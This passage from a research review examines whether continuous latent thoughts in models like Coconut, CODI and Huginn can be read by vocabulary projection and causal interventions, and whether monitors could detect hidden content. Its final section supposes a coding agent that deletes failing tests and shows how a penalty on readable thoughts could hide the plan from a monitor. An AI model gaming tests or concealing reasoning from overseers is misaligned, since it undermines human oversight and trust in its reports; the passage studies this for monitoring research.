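Unlike a soft token, a thought in Coconut or CODI has no weights on specific words, so a reader has to project it onto the vocabulary and interpret the resulting list. That list can mislead in two ways that are easy to confuse.

In Carmen's problem, the second thought projected to 30, with 20 and 300 ranked lower. If the model was undecided between these numbers, the thought held a superposition of hypotheses. Someone who read only the top token would miss 20 and 300 but could find them further down the list. If the same thought also encoded that the crosswords were finished, that would be concealed content, because no token in the list would refer to it.

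To test whether a thought carries more than a superposition of the tokens it decodes to, a researcher can replace it with a thought from a slightly different problem and check how the answer changes. If the new answer follows a number that was already in the list of decoded tokens, a superposition is enough to explain the change. If it follows something that isn't in the list, the thought carried content that decoding missed. The researcher has to decide in advance how many of the top-ranked tokens to include in the list, because the full vocabulary of 50,257 tokens contains every short number.

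Rizvi-Martel and colleagues define superposition differently, as a distribution over several continuations that the hidden state encodes "in some basis of computation". By that definition, a model could hold a superposition that doesn't appear in any list of decoded tokens.

### Coconut's apparent search

The claim that continuous thoughts hold several hypotheses comes mainly from ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that Hao and colleagues designed to require planning. Each puzzle lists relations between invented categories, such as "Every bompus is a wumpus", and asks which of two categories someone belongs to. The relations form a graph with many dead ends. A model that writes out its steps often takes a wrong branch early, then either makes up a relation or ends at an irrelevant category.

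Hao and colleagues based this claim on making the model switch back to words after one or two thoughts, not on vocabulary projection. Across the test set, the model usually spread its probability over several candidates after one thought and over fewer after two. It also judged categories near the end of a path more accurately than those further back. They concluded that Coconut performs something like a breadth-first search, which explores all branches one level at a time and drops the bad ones once it can recognize them.

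These probabilities are limited evidence that the model searches several branches at once. When it continues in words, it can still attend to the whole puzzle, so its probabilities reflect the question as well as the thought. An ordinary model also spreads its probability over several words before it samples one, even when it isn't searching. In a search, later thoughts would have to build on several branches at once. Hao and colleagues trained a version that replaced the thoughts with a fixed pause token, which feeds nothing about the branches back into the model. It scored 96.6% on ProsQA, compared with 97.0% for Coconut.

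### A construction in which superposition works

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that such a search is possible. They considered a directed graph, a starting node and two candidate destinations, only one of which the start can reach. They then wrote down weights for a two-layer transformer whose thought after c steps is

t(c) = (1/√n(c)) · Σ u(v)

The sum runs over all n(c) nodes v within c steps of the start, and u(v) is the embedding of node v.

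The first layer stores the start and end nodes of each relation in the prompt at a single position. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every relation whose start node it already contains and adds the end nodes. A final step removes nodes with tiny weights, which are noise, and makes the remaining weights equal. Each thought extends every branch by one step. Once the number of thoughts exceeds the graph's diameter (the longest distance between two connected nodes), the thought contains every reachable node, and the model picks whichever candidate is in it.

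The best known method for written reasoning in a fixed-depth transformer needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of nodes. No one has proved that written reasoning needs that many, and Zhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, so the proof doesn't establish that continuous thoughts are strictly more powerful.

A reader could decode these thoughts perfectly if, as the proof assumes, the embeddings all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If the start node has four neighbours, the first thought contains five nodes. Its dot product is 1/√5, or about 0.45, with each of their embeddings and zero with every other token's, so the five nodes would tie at the top of the decoded list.

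A space can't hold more mutually perpendicular vectors than it has dimensions, so GPT-2's 50,257 token embeddings, which have 768 dimensions, can't all be perpendicular to each other. A sum of several embeddings will therefore also resemble some unrelated tokens, which makes the list of decoded tokens harder to interpret.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer model from scratch on a version of ProsQA in which every node has its own token. This model solved nearly all the puzzles. Models of the same size solved about 75%, whether they reasoned in writing or answered directly, and a 12-layer model that reasoned in writing solved 83%. Guessing would score 50%. As in the proof, the thoughts had larger dot products with reachable nodes than with unreachable ones.

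The weights were far from equal, though. The thoughts were closest to nodes on the correct path, and by the fourth step the model gave relations on that path more than three times as much attention as the average relation at the edge of its search. It learned a similar pattern even when the researchers trained it to name a random node at the edge of the search instead of showing it the correct path.

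### Looking for superposition in trained models

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues looked for superposition in Soft Thinking, in a Coconut model fine-tuned from GPT-2, and in Coconut models trained from scratch. They found signs of it only in small models trained from scratch.

For Soft Thinking, the researchers projected the hidden states at several layers onto the vocabulary and measured the entropy. It changed across the layers almost as it does in ordinary written reasoning and fell nearly to zero at the end. Because Soft Thinking's mixtures are usually close to a single token, the researchers also fed Qwen2-1.5B artificial mixtures of random tokens with equal weights. The entropy still collapsed in the last layers, however many tokens they mixed. It stayed high in a copy of the model with random weights, so the collapse comes from training. But these measurements all rely on vocabulary projection,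 so they could miss a superposition stored in directions that the projection barely shows.

The fine-tuned Coconut model solved 99.0% of ProsQA puzzles with its thoughts and 96.6% without any. The researchers projected the thoughts to compare, at each step, the probabilities of the correct next category, its wrong neighbours and the final answer. In a model that reasons in writing, the correct next category had the highest probability until the last step. In Coconut, the final answer had the highest probability from the start. This suggests that the thoughts matter so little because the model worked out the answer while reading the question and then copied it from thought to thought.

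The two-layer model trained from scratch behaved more like the model in the proof. The correct next node had the highest probability at the intermediate steps, while its wrong neighbours kept a good share. Removing the thoughts greatly reduced the model's accuracy, but this effect disappeared in deeper models.

| Accuracy | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With thoughts | 94.5% | 96.2% | 80.7% | 61.6% |
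| Without thoughts | 13.8% | 16.0% | 62.8% | 63.0% |

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that models with spare capacity find shortcuts, and that pretraining on text teaches a model to commit to one token. The table only partly supports the first conclusion. The 12-layer model barely beat guessing, so it may have failed to learn the task rather than found a shortcut. The small model's 13.8% without its thoughts is far below guessing, which suggests that removing them made it produce something other than one of the two candidates. The second conclusion is incomplete, because a small model that first learned to write out its steps still showed superposition afterwards. Practice at predicting tokens therefore can't fully explain why a model commits to one.

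A wide spread of tokens does not establish superposition either. *Lapras* (2026), which applies continuous thoughts to questions about time series, reports an example in which six thoughts were about as spread out as an even choice among 22 tokens. The model settled on one token only when it began its answer. The tokens could equally be unrelated, though the paper interprets the spread as each thought keeping several continuations open. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, rarely found two different intermediate results in one thought on arithmetic problems. Their control models, which had no fed-back vectors, reproduced Coconut's search pattern on the logic puzzles.

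### Do the models need their thoughts?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe argue that researchers should show that a model needs its thoughts before interpreting them. They cut the reasoning short after zero to five of the six thoughts and noted when the answer stopped changing. The table gives the average share of the reasoning that each model needed to reach its final answer.

| Base model and task | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
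|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, arithmetic | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, arithmetic | 91% | 23% | 38% |
| GPT-2, ProsQA | 98% | 0% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ProsQA | 75% | 0% | 1% |

On ProsQA, Coconut's answer was already fixed before the first thought. The model might still search for the answer while reading the question, but the search doesn't have to happen in the thoughts. The answer was also fixed before the first thought on PrOntoQA, an older set of logic puzzles that doesn't require a search. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that always moving to the category with the most branches solves every PrOntoQA puzzle, and this amounts to counting how often each name appears.

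The researchers also trained single models that could answer directly, after written reasoning, or after continuous thoughts, to separate the benefit of the thoughts from the benefit of the training. The advantage of continuous thoughts on the logic puzzles almost disappeared. Even on arithmetic, the GPT-2 version of Coconut scored 22.1% with thoughts and 22.4% without. CODI gained about six points from its thoughts on GPT-2 and lost about two on Llama, although an earlier experiment of the same design had found a gain of five. Much of the improvement that papers credit to continuous thoughts may therefore come from training on written solutions.

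### How much of the arithmetic is readable

Dilgren and Wiegreffe limited their decoding to arithmetic because the models do depend on their thoughts there. They wrote a program that searches the top ten tokens of each thought for a known correct solution. It works backwards from the answer, checking that the numbers in each step appear earlier than the result. It ignores operators such as plus and minus signs because they rarely appear among the tokens.

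For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the program found the standard solution in 54% of correctly answered problems. That rose to 65% when any of several valid solutions counted, and to 93% when the program could also take numbers directly from the question. For the other three models, the figure was 65% to 71% with numbers from the question and 8% to 17% without them. In those models, the program could decode the intermediate results but seldom the numbers that went into them.

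The higher figures are easier to reach than they seem, because in a two-step problem with numbers allowed from the question, only one intermediate result has to appear in the thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched for five solutions to other problems of the same length, and found at least one in only 2% to 8% of cases, so a search over ten tokens per thought does not find just any solution. A harder test would be to search for wrong solutions that use the same question's numbers.

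Longer solutions were harder to find. For Coconut on GPT-2, the share found fell from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones, and for CODI it fell from 85% to 20%. Some of this drop is unavoidable because all four intermediate results of a five-step solution have to appear. If each appeared independently, the five-step figures would imply a rate of about 79% per result for Coconut and 67% for CODI, still below the two-step rates. Coconut's training may explain some of the rest, because it assigns two thoughts to each of the first three steps and none to later ones.

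Dilgren and Wiegreffe examined cases in which the program failed although the model was right, and found fairly ordinary reasons. In one, the model skipped a step by adding three numbers at once. In another, it seemed to store 30% as "30", while the program searched for 30/100. In a third, the intermediate result 21 was missing, but the tokens 210 and 2100 appeared. They conclude that their figures understate how readable the thoughts are. That is plausible, but a few examples can't show how many failures have such explanations.

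The program also found the correct solution in 24% to 36% of the problems that the models got wrong. In one problem, Bailey has $100 after receiving $5 a week for 8 weeks, and the model has to work out how much she started with. Coconut's thoughts included 40 and 100, and the correct answer, 60, was among the top ten tokens at the end, but the model added the numbers and answered 140. A reader who saw 40 and 100 couldn't have told whether the model would add or subtract them.

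### Reading without knowing the solution

Someone monitoring a model usually doesn't have a correct solution to search for. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore developed a second method, forward chaining, which builds a solution from the thoughts and tests it. It treats the highest-ranked whole number in a thought as the result of a step and lists the calculations that could have produced it from numbers in the question and earlier thoughts. It then changes a number in the question, reruns the model, and checks whether the result in the thought changes as the calculation predicts.

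In one problem, Ali has won 22 medals, Izzy has won 5 fewer, and the total number of medals given out is 10 times what they have together. One of CODI's thoughts decodes to 17, which could be 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10. When the researchers changed the 5 to a 6, the thought decoded to 16, which matches the first calculation. The second would give 18, so the model must have been working out how many medals Izzy has.

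Each step gets three such tests. On 460 problems with suitable numbers, the method found a complete solution for 93% of the correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2 when each step had to pass at least one test, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. The 93% is too high, because the wrong calculation in the medal problem also passed one test. But a correct calculation can fail a test if the changed question leads the model to solve the problem differently or make a mistake. The method found complete solutions less often for wrong answers, by up to 62 percentage points, so a thought that can't be read this way may be a useful warning that the answer is wrong.

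Switching the base model from GPT-2 to the larger Llama-3.2-1B made little difference to the share of solutions found with CODI, but reduced it by up to 49 points with Coconut. The early-stopping results suggest a simpler explanation for this drop than larger models' reasoning being harder to decode. The Llama version of Coconut reached its final answer after less than a quarter of its thoughts, so they probably contained less reasoning to find. It was also trained with one thought per step, compared with two for GPT-2, and it scored about ten points below the published result for the same combination. With so many differences, this comparison provides little evidence about the effect of size.

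An earlier study of CODI on Llama found that in three-step problems, the third thought holds the first intermediate result and the fifth holds the second. Overwriting thoughts with vectors from other problems confirmed that the model depends on these results. Dilgren and Wiegreffe relied on this layout when designing their tests. The layout differs between models, so experience reading one may not carry over to another. CODI on GPT-2 tends to alternate between thoughts that decode to a result and thoughts that don't, while Coconut shows no such pattern.

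### Answers that follow an unreadable thought

These methods test whether the tokens match a sensible calculation, not whether the answer depends on what the tokens show. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) came closer to testing this with a strict reading that used only the top token of each thought. On that reading, all the intermediate results appeared in order in 38.5% of problems for CODI and 19.1% for Coconut, both on Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 3.8% for a model with six pause tokens instead of thoughts.

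They then made a twin of each problem by changing one number, gave the model the original question with the twin's thoughts, and checked which answer it produced. Among twins with a different intermediate result, CODI gave the twin's answer in 40.3% of cases, but the top tokens also showed the twin's values in only 16.1% of cases. So in about 24% of cases, the thoughts changed the answer as predicted although the top tokens didn't show the values responsible.

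This is the closest anyone has come to the test described at the start of the section, but it is inconclusive. A number in second place counted as missing, so some of these cases may be superpositions that a longer list would reveal. Repeating the test with the top ten or hundred tokens would show how many cases remain. The top tokens also gave some information about CODI's answers. If they were unrelated to the answers, they would have matched the twin's values in about 10% of pairs where the answer also followed, not 16.1%. In the researchers' own system, which has a trained decoder for its thoughts, the decoded text showed the twin's values in over 90% of cases where the answer followed the twin.

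In Coconut, by contrast, the top tokens showed the twin's values in 44.7% of pairs, but the answer matched the twin's in only 8.9%. Someone reading these tokens would see a sensible calculation, but it usually had little effect on the answer.

### The same state through two lenses

A vector may also seem unreadable because of the method used to read it. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that reasons by repeating some of its layers before it writes each token. Huginn has two opening blocks, four looped blocks and two closing blocks. The researchers read its hidden states with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix directly, and with what they call the coda lens, which first passes the state through the two closing blocks.

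On simple arithmetic questions, the logit lens decoded the output of the fourth looped block as "inc", "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens decoded the same vector as 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. For the first looped block, the logit lens produced numbers instead, and the coda lens produced general words such as "answer" and "clarification". Lu and colleagues conclude that researchers have to check separately for each layer whether a lens works. Because the closing blocks can do further calculation, a number that the coda lens produces might not have been in the vector.

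Lu and colleagues used the best block for each lens to look for signs of step-by-step reasoning. If Huginn calculated 2 × 3 + 1 in two stages, 6 should rise in the list before 7 does. In the 67 questions they examined, all of which the model answered correctly, the intermediate and final answers rose together, with the final answer ahead. In most examples the two briefly swapped places around the sixth pass through the loop, which might mean that the model was revising its answer. They found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning but did not rule it out.

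### What the unread part might be

Even when a reader can follow the calculation, much of each thought remains unexplained. In one version of the medal problem, CODI's third thought decodes to 17 and its fifth to 39, both correct, but the fourth thought's top ten tokens include "anya" and "humans". The fourth vector might be noise, since these models must produce six thoughts even when a problem needs fewer. It might also be redundant. The numbers from the question seldom appear in most models' decoded thoughts, presumably because later steps can get them directly from the question.

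A third possibility is that the decoding method misses information the vectors contain. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that vocabulary projection can only show concepts that fit in a single token. A search can also easily miss a number that is present in a form the search doesn't match, as in the examples of 30% and 21.

The remaining possibility is that the model uses the unread part of its thoughts to reach the answer. In these studies, the best candidate for such content is the choice of operation. A model has to add in one problem and subtract in another, and the mistake about Bailey's money shows how much depends on that choice, yet the operators rarely appear in the top tokens. The thoughts may carry the choice, which would make it hidden content of an innocent kind, or the model may work it out again from the question at every step, in which case the thoughts contain nothing hidden.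 Decoding can't distinguish these cases because it gives the same result in both.

Training may also explain much of what can be read from continuous thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their encouraging results could be an artifact of training on written solutions, which teaches a model to solve problems in the same steps that the researchers then look for. A model trained on answers alone would be the obvious comparison, but the version of Coconut that Hao and colleagues trained without the written stages did no better than a model with no reasoning, so its thoughts would reveal little. The reinforcement learning by You and colleagues doesn't provide this comparison either, because it started from models that had already learned from written solutions.

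Huginn is a partial exception, because its loop didn't learn by replacing written steps, and its states are the hardest to read of any discussed here. It also does very little reasoning without writing. It solved at most 4.9% of grade-school maths problems when it had to answer directly, however often it repeated the loop, and at least 24.9% when it wrote out its steps. Its hidden states may be hard to interpret because they contain reasoning in an unfamiliar form, or because they contain hardly any reasoning.

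## Intervention studies: which parts of a thought affect the answer

In Carmen's problem, the second thought decodes to 30, the time she spends on the crosswords, but the model may never use that number. It could work out the total from the question when it writes the answer, in which case the 30 would be a leftover from training on written steps. A later step may also depend on a part of the thought that doesn't decode to anything sensible. To tell these cases apart, researchers change or remove the thoughts and see how this affects the answer.

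### Readable patterns in models that feed no vectors back

Aswal and colleagues first tested whether the patterns that others had interpreted as search or calculation depend on continuous thoughts. They trained GPT-2 on ProsQA logic puzzles and, separately, on grade-school arithmetic, using Coconut, CODI and two controls. One control follows Coconut's training stages but replaces the thoughts with pause tokens. The other keeps Coconut's fed-back vectors but trains on a stage out of order in 30% of its steps.

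The pause-token model showed the same apparent search as Coconut. Over the first four thoughts, the share of puzzles in which the model's top-ranked candidate led to the right destination rose from 64% to 93% in Coconut and from 65% to 97% in the pause-token model. In the model trained with the disturbed order, which feeds its vectors back exactly as Coconut does, the share fell from 91% to 71%. The pattern therefore seems to come from the training order rather than the feedback.

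On arithmetic problems, some continuous thoughts decode to intermediate results, and in CODI these alternate with thoughts that don't. Both patterns are supposed to be signs that the model uses its thoughts as a scratchpad. But an ordinary GPT-2, trained only on written solutions and then forced to produce vectors, showed a weaker version of the same alternation. Its first four vectors matched an intermediate result in 52%, 7%, 41% and 10% of problems, respectively. CODI built on Llama-3.2-1B did not show the strict alternation.

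### Removing the thoughts

Aswal and colleagues then removed the thoughts at test time. The table shows the results for GPT-2 and how often the arithmetic thoughts decoded to a correct intermediate result.

| Model | Thoughts showing an intermediate result | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Arithmetic, without | Puzzles, with thoughts | Puzzles, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 45.4% | 35.7% | 7.7% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
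| CODI | 41.5% | 41.8% | 25.6% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Pause tokens | 62.1% | 26.4% | 21.4% | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| Coconut, disturbed order | 42.1% | 30.8% | 39.1% | 96.0% | 91.8% |

The pause-token model has the most readable thoughts on arithmetic but loses only five points without them. The model with the disturbed training order has thoughts about as readable as CODI's, and it solves more problems without them. So how often a model's thoughts decode to something sensible is a poor guide to how much it depends on them.

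Coconut's fall to 7.7% without its thoughts probably overstates what they contribute. Coconut is not trained to answer without them, so some of the loss must come from the unfamiliar format. In Hao and colleagues' tests, a GPT-2 trained to answer directly scored 16.5%. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained one model to answer both with and without thoughts, the thoughts made almost no difference.

A model may also use its thoughts when it has them and fall back on another method when it doesn't. To check for this, Aswal and colleagues paired each problem with one that has a different answer. They ran the model on the second problem but inserted hidden states from the first, then measured how far its predictions moved towards those for the first problem. On arithmetic, inserting all six of Coconut's thoughts closed about 69% of the gap, while inserting the hidden states of the whole question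 closed 52%. For CODI, the thoughts closed 48% and the question 60%. On the logic puzzles, inserting the thoughts had little effect, and most of the shift came from the question's hidden states.

### A small set of influential directions

These tests treat each thought as a single unit, but the answer may depend on only some of its 768 directions. To find them, Aswal and colleagues computed, for every problem i, the gradient g(i) of the loss on the correct answer with respect to the thought at a given position. They stacked these gradients as the rows of a matrix and applied a singular value decomposition. The gradient subspace consists of the leading directions, which together account for 95% of the gradients' total squared length. With those directions as the columns of a matrix B, the thought splits into two parts:

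h = h_B + h_rest, where h_B = B Bᵀ h

This is the same construction as the split into visible and dark components, except that the directions come from the loss instead of the unembedding matrix. The researchers then scaled the influential part by a factor α:

h → h_rest + α h_B = h + (α − 1) B Bᵀ h

An α of 0 erases that part, 1 leaves the thought unchanged, and values above 1 amplify the part. As a control, they scaled an equal number of random perpendicular directions in the same way.

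On arithmetic, the subspace had an average of 127 directions in Coconut and 36 in CODI. Erasing it lowered Coconut's accuracy from 35.7% to 9.2%, nearly as far as removing the thoughts, while erasing random directions lowered it only to 34.6%. CODI's accuracy fell from 41.8% to 35.7% when the subspace was erased, and to 41.6% when random directions were. The subspace holds about 14% of the squared length of Coconut's thoughts, less than the roughly 17% that 127 random directions would hold. So the influential part of a thought can't be found by looking for its largest components.

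CODI's subspace also varies in size from one thought to the next. The thoughts that usually decode to an intermediate result had 51 to 64 influential directions, and the thoughts between them had 13 to 18. This fits the idea that the readable thoughts carry more varied information, though the number of directions doesn't measure how strongly the answer depends on them.

The model with the disturbed training order was more accurate with no thoughts, but erasing the influential directions from its thoughts cut its accuracy from 30.8% to 9.9%. It evidently has another way to reach the answer, which it uses when the thoughts are missing, but damaged thoughts still cause errors. From a removal test alone, the thoughts would have seemed useless.

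Amplification is harder to interpret. In the logic puzzles, erasing the subspace had no effect on Coconut, but multiplying it by 100 changed 34% of its answers, compared with 1% for random directions. Aswal and colleagues conclude that influence is a matter of degree, and that even apparently ignored thoughts have some. However, no thought gets that large in normal use, so the experiment shows only that later layers can respond to these directions. On arithmetic, amplifying random directions tenfold changed more of Coconut's answers (80%) than amplifying the influential ones did (66%). Large changes in any direction probably disrupt the model, because its layers never received such inputs in training.

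The results were nearly the same when the researchers computed the gradients from the model's own predicted answer instead of the correct one. A similar experiment on Llama-3.2-1B also found that influence was concentrated in a subset of the 2,048 directions, averaging 303 for Coconut on arithmetic and 168 for CODI. But the method can't identify what information the influential directions carry.

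### Early thoughts as causal hubs

Chang and colleagues, who studied Coconut and CODI on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, are more confident about what the thoughts contain. They concluded that the vectors are faithful, compressed versions of written reasoning steps, and that the early vectors are "causal hubs" that largely determine the answer.

The claim of faithfulness rests on comparisons with a similar model that reasons in writing. Chang and colleagues trained a linear map from each group of thoughts to the hidden state at the end of the matching written step. The map raised the cosine similarity between the two (how closely they point in the same direction) by 0.61. When the team projected the thoughts onto the vocabulary, the top token matched the written step 38% of the time. These results show that the thoughts correspond to written steps, but not that the model uses this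 correspondence. Both sets of vectors also come from the same questions, so a map could match them partly through information about the question alone.

The causal evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Removing all the thoughts changed only 10.7% of answers, and keeping just the first one reduced this to 8.7%. If the first thought were a hub, keeping it should have preserved far more answers. Stronger evidence comes from editing the second thought without changing its length. Rotating it towards a vector associated with an answer changed 21.5% of answers, and moving it one step along the gradient towards the correct answer changed 24.1%. But both edits were designed to change the answer, so they show that editing an early thought is an effective way to steer the model, not that early thoughts normally control the answer.

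Chang and colleagues also transplanted whole sequences of thoughts from one problem to another. They emphasize that 48.3% of these transplants pushed the model in the donor problem's direction, compared with 30.0% for transplanted written reasoning. But transplanting thoughts changed only 2.5% of final answers, compared with 95.0% for written reasoning.

Other evidence on early thoughts is mixed. When Aswal and colleagues inserted hidden states from another problem, each of Coconut's first three thoughts closed 38% to 40% of the gap on its own, while the sixth closed only 7%. Early thoughts should have some advantage, because a change to one can spread through every later thought. CODI's first five thoughts, however, were about equally influential. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, replaced one thought at a time with zeros and often found the largest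 effect in the middle of the sequence. They also found that influence tends to skip steps. In Coconut, early thoughts often affected the final one directly, whereas written steps mostly affected the next one. The position of the most important thought therefore seems to depend on the model, so a monitor couldn't inspect only the first one or two.

### Thoughts that the model can do without

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, concluded nearly the opposite of Chang and colleagues, calling Coconut's thoughts uninterpretable placeholders. They trained each of four models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, to reason in writing or with five continuous thoughts, then swapped the reasoning between unrelated questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Swapping written reasoning lowered accuracy by 19 to 50 points, while swapping continuous thoughts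 lowered it by at most 3.4 points and slightly raised it for two models.

Exchanging the thoughts still changed 8% to 23% of answers. Accuracy stayed almost level, so the changes must have corrected answers nearly as often as they introduced errors. We would expect this if the thoughts influenced the model's answers without carrying useful information about the question. The test also favors written reasoning, which often states an answer that the model can copy.

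In a second test, the researchers trained probes to detect whether a hidden state belonged to a particular persona, then made the smallest change that would move it towards the persona they wanted. When they did this to Llama 3's written reasoning, the share of answers with the intended happy tone rose from 26% to 100%. Changing the continuous thoughts raised it only from 3% to 3.75%. This test provides weaker evidence than the exchange, because the model may not respond to a direction that a probe can detect.

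Kshirsagar tested a chess model, built on Qwen3-14B, that produces four thoughts before it explains and names a move. The table shows how often its move was legal on 100 boards with different vectors in the thought positions, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Content of the thought positions | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% |
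| One average thought, the same for every board | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of similar length | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44% | 57% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

The average thought is the most informative case, because it has the usual size and direction but contains nothing about the board. Substituting it did not reduce accuracy. Repeating the tests on 1,000 boards after reinforcement learning confirmed that replacing the content had no measurable effect on legality, while removing the positions had a small effect. Kshirsagar concludes that training stored most of the benefit of latent reasoning in the weights, and that the model doesn't use its thoughts as a scratchpad.

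The thoughts themselves support this. Their cosine similarity between different boards was about 0.99, so the model produces almost the same four vectors every time. Two vectors of equal length with that similarity still differ by about 14% of their length, which leaves some room for information about the board. Replacing the thoughts with their average removes that difference too, and doing so did not reduce how often the model played legal moves. But legality is a coarse measure, and the model played a different move on about 8% of boards with the average thought. The study also trained only one model of each kind, so a second training run might give different results.

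Models that reason about images show a similar pattern. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) found that the models' latent vectors changed little when the image or question changed. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested four such designs and found that each had at least one uninformative replacement for its vectors that left accuracy about the same.

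### Why the results differ

The studies' measurements agree more than their conclusions do. Removing every thought left nearly 90% of answers unchanged in Chang and colleagues' models, which is close to what the sceptical studies found. The outlier is Coconut on GPT-2, whose arithmetic accuracy fell by 28 points.

How much the thoughts affect the answer depends largely on the task. Aswal and colleagues used the same methods on arithmetic and logic puzzles, and only the arithmetic models depended on their thoughts. Li and colleagues likewise found that zeroing a thought changed more answers in arithmetic than in commonsense questions. Recalling a fact for MMLU requires few intermediate results, and a model may be able to determine whether a chess move is legal while it reads the board.

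Training also affects how much a model depends on its thoughts. Zhang, Tang and colleagues trained their models on PrOntoQA, which a model can solve by counting names, and then tested them on general knowledge. That training would not have taught the models to use thoughts for the test questions. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared Coconut and CODI with CoLaR, which trains each thought to match an average of the vectors for several written tokens. Without its thoughts, CoLaR solved almost no arithmetic problems and did no better than guessing on ProsQA, where Coconut and CODI barely changed. This result is good evidence that training can make a model depend on its thoughts even when a shortcut exists. It doesn't establish that the thoughts contain sound reasoning, because the model might fail without them simply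 because it never had to answer that way in training.

The effect of model size is less certain. Li and colleagues found that zeroing a thought changed fewer answers in stronger base models, presumably because they can solve more problems while reading the question. But when Aswal and colleagues removed CODI's thoughts, accuracy fell by 21 points on Llama and 16 on the smaller GPT-2, so larger models don't always depend less on their thoughts.

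Some disagreement also comes from the choice of intervention. Zeros harmed the chess model far more than random vectors did, although neither contains any information about the board, so the damage must come from the strangeness of the input. The effects that Li and colleagues measured with zeros may therefore be too large. Switch, a maths reasoning model that Kshirsagar discusses, showed a similar order of effects. On problems that Switch had solved using its latent steps, zeros lowered accuracy from 100% to 33.3%, skipping the steps lowered it by 19 points, and random vectors lowered it by 9.5. Its developers took this as evidence that the latent steps matter, while Kshirsagar took a similar pattern as evidence that their content doesn't. The 9.5-point drop favours the developers' view, but accuracy could only fall on problems selected because Switch had solved them.

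On balance, small models trained on arithmetic use their continuous thoughts, but there is little evidence that models use them for logic puzzles, general knowledge or chess. Arithmetic is therefore the best place to look for hidden content that affects the answer.

### Do the influential directions lie in the dark space?

If the influential directions overlap heavily with the dark space, models use a part of their thoughts that the usual reading misses. If they hardly overlap, the dark space may be mostly irrelevant to continuous thoughts, whatever it does in ordinary models. There appears to be no published measurement of this overlap, but it would be simple to compute. With B holding the k influential directions and V_dark the dark ones,

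overlap = ‖V_darkᵀ B‖² / k

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The result is the average share of an influential direction's squared length that lies in the dark space. It would be 1 if all the influential directions were dark and 0 if none were, and two unrelated sets of directions would give about 5%. Aswal and colleagues have released their trained models, so nobody would need to train new ones.

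The existing counts limit the possible overlap. GPT-2's dark space has about 38 directions, while Coconut's gradient subspace on arithmetic has 127, so the dark space can contain at most about 30% of the directions that matter to Coconut. CODI's 36 directions could all fit inside it.

This measure gives the most and least influential directions equal weight, though. A second one avoids that by using the gradients themselves:

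dark share = Σ ‖V_darkᵀ g(i)‖² / Σ ‖g(i)‖²

This could be well above 30% even in Coconut if the few directions that dominate the gradients are dark. In CODI, researchers should take the gradient at the hidden state they would decode, before the small network between thoughts, so that the gradient includes any amplification by that network.

Both measures should be compared with what a reader of the top ten tokens sees. For each problem, one could also calculate how much of the gradient lies in the space spanned by those tokens' rows of the unembedding matrix. In GPT-2, about 720 dimensions are neither dark nor directly reflected in those ten tokens, and much of what influences the answer could lie in those dimensions.

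Gradients also measure only the effect of small changes. As with thought B in the toy model, the gradient along a dark direction can be zero even when a large change in that direction would affect the answer, so a low overlap would not rule out hidden content.

A causal intervention could show more directly whether the dark component of a thought affects the answer. Researchers would take two arithmetic problems with different answers and replace the dark component of the first problem's thought with that of the second's at the same position, keeping the vector's length the same. They would check that the thought's top ten decoded tokens hadn't changed, then let the model continue and see whether its answer moved towards the second problem's. As a control, they could swap a matched band of more visible directions, as Kuleshova and colleagues did in ordinary models.

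If the answer changed to the second problem's answer only when the dark component came from that problem, the model would be using problem-specific information that the decoded tokens don't show. If dark components from any other problem disrupted the answer equally, the cause could be a confidence signal or an unfamiliar input. If nothing changed, the next step would be to swap the visible directions that barely affect the top ten tokens.

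## Training experiments: does rewarding readable reasoning move it out of sight?

Nobody trained the models discussed so far to have presentable thoughts, but a developer might want to. Suppose a coding agent's thoughts decode to "delete", "failing" and "tests" shortly before it deletes the tests that fail. An obvious remedy is to continue training the agent with a penalty on thoughts that decode to such words:

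L = L_task + λ · P(Wh)

Here P grows with the logits of the forbidden words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The worry is that the penalty would remove the words while leaving the plan in place.

### Why a penalty might miss the plan

The gradient of the penalty along a singular direction v(i) of the unembedding matrix W is proportional to the singular value σ(i), so it is small in directions that have little effect on the logits. In Coconut, the gradient of the task loss is not scaled by σ(i) in this way.

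In the toy model, let token 1 be the forbidden word and token 2 a harmless one, and let the penalty be the difference between their logits. For a thought h, this difference is 2h₁ − 2h₂ + 0.02h₃, with gradient (2, −2, 0.02). One training step of size 1 against that gradient changes thought A from (3, 1, 5) to (1, 3, 4.98). The harmless token now has a probability of 98%, as the forbidden one did before. The third number has barely changed, so a unit in the next layer that reads it outputs 4.98 instead of 5. If that unit triggers the deletion, the agent still deletes the tests, even if it has no intention to hide anything.

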